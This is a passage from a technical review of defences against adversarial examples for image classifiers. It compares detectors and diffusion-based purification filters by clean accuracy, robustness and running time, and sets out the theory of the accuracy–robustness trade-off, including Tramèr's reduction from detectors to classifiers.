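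SFAD's false-alarm rate also rose on Tiny ImageNet, to 16.4% against a target of 10%. Feature squeezing stayed near 5% on all four of the review's datasets, probably because its threshold came from half of each dataset's test pictures. This controls false alarms well, but only if the operator can collect pictures like the ones users will send.

Some of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' experiments failed, leaving altered pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly. On MNIST the detector flagged 20% of these, about five times its rate on untouched digits. The rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were similar, though only a handful of attacks failed there. Xu and colleagues reasonably treat these alarms as useful, since they give early warning of an attacker. But they also show that a change can set off the detector without misleading the classifier. Harmless processing, such as compression,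 would probably have a weaker effect than a failed attack, because a failed attack still pushes the picture towards another class.

The obvious remedy is to include noisy, harmless pictures in the data used to train or tune the detector. The standard training procedure for LID and KD+BU already includes pictures with random noise, labelled as harmless, and Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend the same for NSS. For a detector with a simple threshold, adding noisy pictures to the tuning sample raises the threshold, so more attacks get through. The operator then has to decide how many more missed attacks to accept in order to flag fewer harmless pictures from bad cameras.

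The overall false-alarm rate can also be much lower than the rate for some users. If one picture in ten comes from a source with a 22% false-alarm rate, and the rest have a 5% rate, the overall rate is 6.7%, only slightly above 5%. But the system refuses more than one in five pictures from people who depend on that source, and sending another picture from the same camera may not help.

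## How much clean accuracy do filters that alter every input cost?

A filter alters every picture and refuses none, so it has no false-alarm rate. It lowers clean accuracy if the classifier does worse on the altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the loss ranges from 0.3 points for a light rounding of colours to about 5 points for DiffPure, the best-known filter based on an image generator. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure's loss may be as large as 35 points.

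This loss is easier to measure than a detector's. Running the classifier on filtered test pictures gives the end-to-end clean accuracy directly, with no assumption about where false alarms fall. The result is a net figure:

accuracy after filtering = *a* − *b* + *r*

Here *a* is the accuracy without the filter, *b* is the share of ordinary pictures that are classified correctly without the filter but wrongly with it, and *r* is the share that are classified wrongly without the filter but correctly with it. A loss of 2 points could mean that the filter caused errors on 2% of pictures, or that it caused errors on 5% and corrected 3%. Users get no warning when the filter causes an error. Refusing a picture may do less harm than misclassifying it, but every mistake a filter causes counts as a full error.

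### Rounding colours and smoothing pixels

The simplest filters need no training. Xu and colleagues tested each of their squeezers alone, giving the classifier only the filtered image, before combining them into a detector.

| Filter | CIFAR-10: ordinary pictures | CIFAR-10: attacked pictures | ImageNet: ordinary pictures | ImageNet: attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.3% | 69.70% | 2.8% |
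| 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 20.6% | 69.40% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 44.8% | 68.00% | 52.1% |
| Non-local smoothing | 91.18% | 53.0% | 65.40% | 57.1% |
| 2×2 median | 89.29% | 77.3% | 65.40% | 68.1% |
| 3×3 median | – | – | 62.10% | 67.2% |

The attackers didn't know about the filters, so the columns for attacked pictures show how thoroughly each filter cleans, and a system's robust accuracy would be lower. (The unfiltered ImageNet figure differs slightly from the 68.36% in the previous section, probably because this test used a smaller sample.)

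Colour rounding shows the trade-off most clearly. Rounding to five bits leaves 32 levels for each colour value, about 8 steps apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value moves by at most 4 steps. Rounding to four bits leaves 16 levels, 17 steps apart, so a value can move by up to 8 steps. Attackers are usually allowed to change values by the same amount, but four-bit rounding lowers clean accuracy by only 1.7 points because its errors aren't chosen to mislead the classifier. The wider spacing also erases more of an attacker's changes, and accuracy on attacked pictures rises from 21% to 45%.

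Within each type of filter, stronger settings always lowered clean accuracy more, but they didn't always give more protection. On ImageNet, the 3×3 median filter lost 3.3 points more clean accuracy than the 2×2 version and did slightly worse on attacked pictures. Non-local smoothing and the 2×2 median filter lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by the same amount, but accuracy on attacked pictures was 11 points higher with the median filter.

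The same filter also affects accuracy differently across datasets. The 2×2 median filter lowers it by 0.15 points on MNIST, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet. MNIST's handwritten digits are thick strokes on a plain background, which smoothing barely changes. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a two-pixel window can blur details such as a cat's ear. The drop on ImageNet is larger than I would expect for the 224-pixel-wide images used here, probably because many of the 1,000 classes differ in fine detail.

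Of the filters in the table, only 5-bit colour leaves clean accuracy above that of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 2024 (93.68%), and it is the weakest filter. Xu and colleagues considered colour rounding too weak to use alone, even against attackers who don't know about it. Applying the median filter to every picture lowers clean accuracy slightly more than using it as the main part of their detector, which classifies about 90.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly if false alarms are independent of errors.

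There is less evidence on compression. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues in which saving pictures as very low-quality JPEG files undid at most 30% of the successful attacks made with a simple method. The experiment did not measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that JPEG compression and simple blurring leave unmanipulated pictures nearly unchanged, while diffusion filters alter them more. Mild compression therefore probably reduces clean accuracy only slightly, though it also leaves more of an attack in place.

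### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification replaces these fixed rules with a diffusion model, as denoised smoothing does, but without the certificate. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the standard version, DiffPure. It first mixes the picture *x* with random noise:

noisy picture = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · noise

The operator sets the amount of noise by choosing a time *t*\* between 0 and 1. At *t*\* = 0, α is 1 and the picture is unchanged. As *t*\* grows, α falls towards 0 and noise makes up more of the picture. The diffusion model then works back from *t*\* to 0 in small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

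DiffPure uses *t*\* = 0.1 for the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget, or about 100 denoising steps. With the noise schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), the noisy picture keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 colour steps. That is five times the largest change an attacker may make, so the noise swamps both the attack and the picture's fine detail.

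Nie and colleagues prove a result about each side of this trade-off. Adding noise never makes the distributions of ordinary and attacked pictures easier to tell apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the attack gradually washes out. The cleaned picture can also drift away from the original. For an ordinary picture, with no attack to remove, their bound on the distance between the two becomes

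distance ≤ √(e^(2γ) − 1) · *C*₁ + γ · *C*₂

with a probability as high as one likes, where γ grows with *t*\* and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that don't depend on it. At *t*\* = 0 the bound is zero. At any higher setting, even a harmless picture may change. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that accuracy must fall, but in their experiments clean accuracy fell steadily as *t*\* rose.

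On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was 91.03% at *t*\* = 0.075 and 89.02% at *t*\* = 0.1. RobustBench's undefended network of the same design gets 94.78%, so the losses are 3.8 and 5.8 points. Robust accuracy rises with *t*\* at first, but beyond some point the noise hides what the picture shows and robust accuracy falls too.

Filters remove detail that some tasks need more than others, so a filter's designer can't state the loss in clean accuracy without knowing the classifier's task. Nie and colleagues also filtered photographs of faces for two classifiers, one that detected glasses and one that detected smiles. Raising *t*\* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points for glasses and 2.2 points for smiles.

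### What stricter tests changed

DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 70.64%, seemed better than that of adversarial training on the same network. Lee and Kim tested it with a stronger adaptive attack and got 46.84%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, strengthened the attack again and got 45.83%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout. DiffPure therefore lowers clean accuracy about as much as first reported, but it gives much less protection.

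Other filters did worse in Lee and Kim's tests. DISCO, which uses a learned model to predict the clean colours, went from 47.18% robust accuracy under an older attack to zero. GDMP, a diffusion filter that steers the cleaned picture back towards the input, showed how misleading good clean accuracy can be:

| Steering in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, older attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
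|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Towards similar pixel values | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Towards similar visual structure | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Steering raised clean accuracy by 6 points and, under the older attack, lowered robust accuracy by only about one point. Tests with the stronger attack showed that steering had removed most of the protection. The input contains both the picture's detail and the attacker's changes, and a filter that preserves one tends to preserve the other.

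Combining predictions from several runs can recover some of the clean accuracy lost to diffusion, because the noise is random and the same picture may get different labels on different runs. In Lee and Kim's tests with twice DiffPure's usual *t*\*, combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points and left robust accuracy about the same. Their own filter cleans each picture eight times, with light noise in the early rounds and heavier noise later, and combines ten of these runs. Its clean accuracy is 90.16%, about the same as DiffPure's, and its robust accuracy is 55.82%.

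### Cleaning suspicious pictures more

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, although most pictures contain no attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, propose SSNI, which sets the noise for each picture separately. A pre-trained network estimates in which direction, and how steeply, the picture would have to change to look more typical. The steepness gives a suspicion score *s*, which tends to be higher for attacked pictures, and SSNI converts it into a noise level:

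*t*(*x*) = (*t*\* + *b*) / (1 + e^(−(*s* − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average score of 5,000 ordinary pictures, τ sets how sharply the noise rises with the score, and the adjustment *b* lets very suspicious pictures get more noise than the usual amount, *t*\*. If *b* is small, a picture with an average score gets about half the usual noise.

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three existing filters and attacked each combination with full knowledge of the defence. They used a WideResNet-28-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 with perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

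| Filter | Clean accuracy, before and after SSNI | Robust accuracy, before and after SSNI |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% → 93.29% | 47.98% → 48.63% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.45% → 94.08% | 36.72% → 40.95% |
| Lee and Kim's filter, CIFAR-10 | 90.10% → 93.55% | 56.05% → 56.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.23% → 70.25% | 30.34% → 33.66% |
| GDMP, ImageNet | 74.22% → 75.07% | 0.39% → 5.21% |
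| Lee and Kim's filter, ImageNet | 70.18% → 72.69% | 42.45% → 43.48% |

DiffPure lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.1 points relative to RobustBench's undefended network, and adding SSNI reduces that loss to 1.5 points. Each test used only 512 images, so the 3.6-point difference is about 18 images. Still, SSNI raised clean accuracy in all six comparisons by more than the variation between runs. The smallest gains in robust accuracy are within that variation, so it's safer to conclude that SSNI doesn't reduce robustness than that it improves it.

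SSNI is in effect a detector inside a filter, except that it cleans a suspicious picture more heavily instead of refusing it. False alarms therefore still degrade unusual but harmless pictures. A grainy photograph would probably get a high score and lose more detail than a sharp one. Sun and colleagues' averages over ordinary test pictures can't show the size of this effect.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that hides parts of a picture and reconstructs them from the rest. Attacks that people can hardly see make these reconstructions much worse, so the filter repeatedly adjusts the picture, within a fixed limit, to reduce the reconstruction error. With a diffusion-based reconstruction network, it reaches 92.03% clean and 50.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

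Filters lose much more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Dou and colleagues report 45.23% for DiffPure on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.75% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's benchmark. Two other recent filters reach about 66%, and their own reaches 70.03%, still almost 11 points below the undefended model. DiffPure's result is so far below the others that its settings may have suited CIFAR-100 badly, but the other filters' losses are also far larger than on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes, a small loss of detail is more likely to make the classifier mistake one class for another.

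### Filters beside adversarially trained models

Lee and Kim compared filters with adversarially trained models on the same data and with the same budget. They attacked both with PGD, but used a version adapted to the filters' randomness when attacking the filters.

| Dataset and budget | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% |
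| | DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| | Lee and Kim's filter | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | Adversarial training | 91.79% | 85.05% |
| | DiffPure | 91.41% | 79.45% |
| | Lee and Kim's filter | 90.16% | 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Adversarial training | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| | DiffPure | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| | Lee and Kim's filter | 70.74% | 42.15% |

The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with the larger budget, the filters have about 2.6 points more clean accuracy but 10 to 19 points less robust accuracy. With the ℓ₂ budget, both their clean and robust accuracy are lower. The filters do best on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim's filter is almost 7 points ahead on clean images and 3 points ahead on attacked ones. The attack on the ImageNet filters took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so their robust accuracy may be somewhat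 overstated.

By the average-accuracy formula from the first section, DiffPure does better on CIFAR-10 than both an undefended network and the adversarially trained one only when between about 9% and 12% of inputs are attacks. The undefended network does better below that range, and the adversarially trained one does better above it. SSNI widens the range to between about 3% and 25%.

That adversarially trained model dates from 2021, and better ones have appeared since. The 2024 record-holder, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, beats DiffPure with SSNI on both measures, but it is a much larger network. A fairer comparison uses the WideResNet-70-16 for both defences. DiffPure with SSNI then has 94.47% clean and 52.47% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained model from 2023 has 93.25% and 70.69%. The filter's clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher, but its robust accuracy is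 18 points lower.

Dou and colleagues report a much better result for a version of their filter that they fine-tuned to help the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it has 93.11% clean accuracy and 75.83% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 91.12% and 63.35% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. But they also explain that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and under the stronger attack they use elsewhere, their filter's robust accuracy is 62.13%. That puts it 2 points ahead of the adversarially trained network on clean images and about a point behind on attacked ones, which is still the best result for a filter here.

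On CIFAR-100, the same fine-tuned filter has 69.87% clean accuracy and 29.91% robust accuracy under the stronger attack. Filters lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model does on this dataset, but the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench is ahead of them on both measures, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

### Seconds per picture

Adversarial training adds computation before the model is deployed, whereas a filter must run on every image, and diffusion makes that slow. Nie and colleagues measured 0.055 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, on a single data-centre GPU. For ImageNet at *t*\* = 0.15, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. At 10.56 seconds each, processing a million images a day would require about 122 such GPUs, compared with one without the filter. Processing images in batches would reduce that number.

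The filters run somewhat faster on newer hardware. On a faster GPU, Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure took 3.9 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on ImageNet, while Lee and Kim's filter took 14.9 and 35.1. Sun and colleagues call SSNI lightweight, which is fair on CIFAR-10, where it adds about half a second to DiffPure, but on ImageNet it adds 5.5 seconds, or about 60%. Dou and colleagues' fine-tuned filter took 29.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, which is a little under a second per picture if that is the time for a whole batch.

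Taking fewer denoising steps is the obvious remedy, and its effect on clean accuracy depends on how the steps work. Li and colleagues compared DiffPure's usual procedure, which adds fresh noise at each step, with a procedure called DDIM, which doesn't:

| Denoising steps | Clean accuracy, usual procedure | Clean accuracy, DDIM | Robust accuracy, usual procedure | Robust accuracy, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
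| 1 | 17.58% | 91.80% | – | 41.41% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 10 | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 100 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |

One DDIM step gives higher clean accuracy than 100 steps of the usual procedure, but lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points. Since DiffPure's running time is roughly proportional to the number of steps, a single step should add only about a tenth of a second on Nie and colleagues' hardware. Someone willing to accept slightly weaker protection can therefore avoid most of the delay.

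### Training the classifier on filtered pictures

A filter lowers clean accuracy because it removes some of the information in the picture and because the classifier has never learned from pictures that look like the filter's output. Training can fix only the second problem. In the denoised smoothing experiments on CIFAR-10, briefly training the classifier on denoised pictures recovered about a third of the clean accuracy lost to the filter under light noise.

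Such training makes the system a defence that modifies the model, so it loses the practical advantages of screening. The operator needs access to the weights, has to retrain after replacing either the filter or the classifier, and can no longer assume that switching off the filter restores the classifier's original answers.

Fine-tuning the filter avoids this. Dou and colleagues trained theirs to reduce the classifier's errors without changing the classifier itself. Clean accuracy rose from 92.03% to 93.11% on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly, from 70.03% to 69.87%, on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points on CIFAR-100. The defence still counts as screening, but the filter is now trained for robustness, and an operator who replaces the classifier would need to check that the gains carry over.

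## Does a detector escape the trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

Adversarial training has lowered clean accuracy in nearly every comparison so far, and theorists disagree about whether this is unavoidable. If it is, a detector may still have some advantage, because it leaves an accurate classifier unchanged and only has to flag inputs that have something wrong with them. According to the known theorems, a detector can resist manipulations up to roughly twice as large as a classifier with the same clean and robust accuracy can.

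### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise. Each of the others comes from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Each of these other features is only weakly correlated with the label, but the average of many predicts it almost perfectly.

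When *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the first feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from η*y* to −η*y*, so that they look exactly like those of the other class. The average then gives the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. The first feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse it. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

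Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ must have

robust accuracy ≤ δ*p* / (1 − *p*)

whenever ε is at least 2η. With *p* = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 1%) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which the first feature alone achieves.

The proof depends on inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Consider an input with label +1 whose first feature is correct. After the attack, its first feature is still +1 but its weak features look like those of class −1. An ordinary input with label −1 looks exactly the same if its first feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it is right about the attacked input only as often as it is wrong about the ordinary one. Ordinary inputs with a wrong first feature make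 up 5% of the total, so a classifier that makes errors on 1% of all inputs can be wrong about at most a fifth of them. It is then right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose first feature is correct. Those are 95% of all inputs, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. (If the classifier makes its clean errors on other inputs instead, its robust accuracy is lower still.)

Tsipras and colleagues consider only classifiers, but their argument also covers detectors if one replaces "wrong" with "wrong or refused". A system that refuses the attacked input also has to refuse the ordinary input that looks the same. A detector therefore doesn't escape the trade-off in this example. With 99% end-to-end clean accuracy, robust accuracy with detection is at most 19% at the same budget.

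In the example above, a detector appears to escape the trade-off only if one measures accepted accuracy. Suppose it refuses every input whose first feature disagrees with the average of the weak ones. It then refuses about 5.1% of ordinary inputs, and the system labels 99.99% of the rest correctly. Its robust accuracy with detection is about 94.9%, because an attacker can't make it mislabel an input whose first feature is correct. Its end-to-end clean accuracy is also 94.9%, very slightly below that of the classifier that uses only the first feature. The detector's advantage is that nearly all its failures on ordinary inputs are refusals instead of mistakes, which matters only if a refusal does less harm than a mistake.

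### How far apart real pictures are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real pictures differ from the example. Its classes overlap because a normal distribution can produce any value, but a picture of a frog is rarely almost identical to a picture of a truck. To check this, they searched four datasets for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

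| Dataset | Closest pair within the training pictures | Closest pair between test and training pictures | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset with merged classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 steps in at least one pixel value, while the usual attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps. The SVHN figure leaves out three examples, including a picture that appears twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

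If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and perfectly robust to changes smaller than *r*. Such a change leaves a picture less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

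A perfect detector could do even better on such data, because it would accept only inputs that belong to one of the classes and refuse everything in between. To get a wrong answer, an attacker would have to move a picture into another class, a distance of at least 2*r*. So when classes are well separated, neither defence needs to lose clean accuracy, and the detector can resist an attack budget twice as large.

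These ideal defences require knowing every possible picture in each class, but a developer has only a sample. Copying the label of the training picture with the closest pixels is a poor way to recognise objects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove the underlying classes are separated, only that very close pairs from different classes are too rare to show up in the datasets.

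There is also some evidence that the true margins are smaller than the table suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures invalid, though none had any value changed by more than 8 steps. A picture can evidently stop showing its own class after a much smaller change than the 54 steps that may separate it from the nearest picture of another class in the dataset.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to current training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of clean training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of clean test pictures. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on training pictures and 43.5% on test pictures. The ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures was 100% in training and fell only to 93.8% on the test set. The robust network learned its training pictures well enough, but much of what it learned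 didn't carry over to new ones.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this problem. On SVHN, it narrowed the clean-accuracy gap between an ordinary network and one robust training method from 3.5 points to 1.5, and raised robust accuracy by about 4 points. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the robust network with the highest clean accuracy still trailed the ordinary one by 7.4 points, compared with 8.3 without dropout.

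The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for real pictures, and mention human vision as the usual example. They are concerned that today's networks get some of their accuracy from weak features that an attacker can reverse, and lose that accuracy when robust training makes those features unusable. Yang and colleagues prove that a better classifier exists if the classes are separated, but not that a network can learn it from 50,000 pictures.

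### Learning from too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines how many examples robust learning needs. It considers two classes of points in *d* dimensions, one scattered around a centre θ and the other around −θ. Each coordinate of θ is typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to *d*^(1/4), so any single coordinate is mostly noise when *d* is large.

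One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. The learner treats the example as an estimate of θ and classifies each new input by which side of the space it falls on. The estimate is poor in every coordinate, but over thousands of coordinates the errors largely cancel.

An attacker can stop them from cancelling. Each coordinate can move by ε in whichever direction hurts most, so the total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights. Since those weights are mostly noise of size σ, this comes to about εσ*d*, while the correct signal is about *d*. The classifier is therefore robust only if εσ is well below 1. Averaging *n* examples reduces the noise in the weights to about σ/√*n*, so the learner needs *n* to be at least about ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √*d*, this means

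*n* ≥ constant × ε²√*d*

unless the budget is so small that one example is already enough. Doubling the budget quadruples the number of examples, and quadrupling the number of dimensions doubles it.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm needs much less data than simple averaging. With fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, every algorithm, however much computing it uses, has a robust error close to 50%, about the same as always giving the same label. With enough examples, accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this model, and averaging gives at most 1% error with or without an attack.

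CIFAR-10 seems to fit this explanation. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attacks on all its training pictures but only 47% of test pictures. The large gains from synthetic images in later work also suggest that data was scarce. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the extra data needn't have labels, because a network can learn to keep its prediction stable on a picture without being told what the picture shows.

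A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for two simple models, extra data can at first widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training pictures, most clearly on MNIST, but that the ordinary network overtook the robust one as they added more.

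Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where a simple filter removes the need for extra data. If every feature of an ordinary input is either −1 or +1, rounding each value to the nearer one erases any small manipulation and leaves ordinary inputs unchanged. MNIST's pixels are mostly close to black or white, and a network with such rounding was nearly as robust there as the best of the time at a budget of 0.1. Colour photographs have no such gap between their possible values, which is one reason the filters in the previous section lose accuracy on them.

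### Turning a detector into a classifier

All these results concern particular kinds of data, but Tramèr proves a relation between detectors and classifiers that holds for any data and any ordinary measure of distance. Let *f* be a classifier combined with a detector, which returns either a label or a refusal for each input. Then one can build a classifier *g* that never refuses, with clean accuracy at least as high as *f*'s end-to-end clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at budget ε/2 at least as high as *f*'s robust accuracy with detection at budget ε.

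The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run *f* on the input. If *f* gives a label, return it.
2. If *f* refuses, search all points within ε/2 of the input for one that *f* labels, and return that label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Clean accuracy can't fall, because *g* repeats every answer that *f* gives and only adds guesses where *f* refused.

To see why *g* is robust, take an ordinary input *x* with label *y* that *f* handles successfully, meaning that *f* labels *x* correctly and, at every point within ε of *x*, either refuses or answers *y*. Suppose an attacker moves *x* to *x′*, at most ε/2 away. If *f* labels *x′*, the label must be *y*. If *f* refuses, the search will still find a point that *f* labels, because *x* is one and lies within ε/2 of *x′*. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of *x′* and so, by the triangle inequality, within ε of *x*, which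 means its label must also be *y*. So *g* gives the correct label under every attack within ε/2 on every input that *f* handles successfully.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer of the two valid messages, so it can detect errors at twice the distance at which it can correct them.

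The theorem extends limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier, however slow, can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at budget ε, then no detector can combine them at budget 2ε, because the construction would turn that detector into such a classifier. (Tramèr's statement of this corollary gives the distance as ε/2, apparently by mistake, since the theorem gives 2ε.) In the example with one reliable feature, this gives a limit on detectors at 4η, weaker than the direct argument's 2η. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a detector needs at least as many examples as a classifier with half its budget. Since the number of examples needed grows with the square of the budget, the lower limit for a detector is a quarter of that for a classifier at the same budget.

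Measurements by Tsipras and colleagues suggest how much halving the perturbation budget might help on real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% clean accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 79.57% clean and 41.93% robust accuracy, and at 4/255 it gave 86.54% and 57.79%. If detectors at 8/255 could do as well as these classifiers at 4/255, they would gain about 7 points of clean accuracy and 16 points of robust accuracy over the 8/255 classifier, but their clean accuracy would still be almost 6 points lower than the ordinary network's. These networks are modest by today's standards, so the example gives only a rough idea of the likely advantage.

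Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by refusing any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. Tramèr therefore calls robust detection and robust classification nearly equivalent if one ignores computing time. But this construction doesn't preserve clean accuracy, because the detector also refuses ordinary inputs that lie too close to a decision boundary. The theorem guarantees only that the detector's clean accuracy is at least the original classifier's *robust* accuracy. The construction would turn the 2024 record-holder, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, into a detector with 73.71% on both measures at 16/255, lowering its clean accuracy by about 20 points.

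### What 14 published detectors implied

Since highly robust classifiers are hard to build, the theorem also gives a quick test of whether a detector's results are believable. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a slow classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated a lower limit from the figures they did report:

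robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + missed attacks + false alarms)

This subtracts some inputs twice, for example when the detector wrongly flags a picture that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway, so the true figure may be higher.

On CIFAR-10, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed at most 19% of attacks with at most 20% false alarms. The classifier had a clean error of 5%, so the robust accuracy with detection was at least 100% − 5% − 19% − 20% = 56% for an ℓ₂ budget of 4. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, whereas the best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%.

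On MNIST, the same detector's results are for an ℓ₂ budget of 8.9, and they can't hold against every attack of that size. The budget is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can usually replace the picture with a genuine image of another digit, which contains nothing for a detector to find.

The survey also includes several of the designs described earlier:

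| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection implied at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ₂ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ₂ 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

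The last row looks doubtful. Feature squeezing's average figures on ImageNet were 68.36% clean accuracy, 8.33% false alarms and about 14% missed attacks, which give only 46% by the same formula. Tramèr may have used other figures from the same paper, such as those for a single type of attack or a more lenient measure of accuracy. Without this row, 11 of the remaining 13 cases would still be suspicious, so the conclusion would hardly change.

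A fairer objection is that Tramèr treats the original papers' results as approximations to the worst case, although many of those papers tested only fixed attacks. Some may not have been meant to claim that no attack could succeed. But anyone who deploys a detector needs to know about the worst case, and the test shows that the published figures are a poor guide to it.

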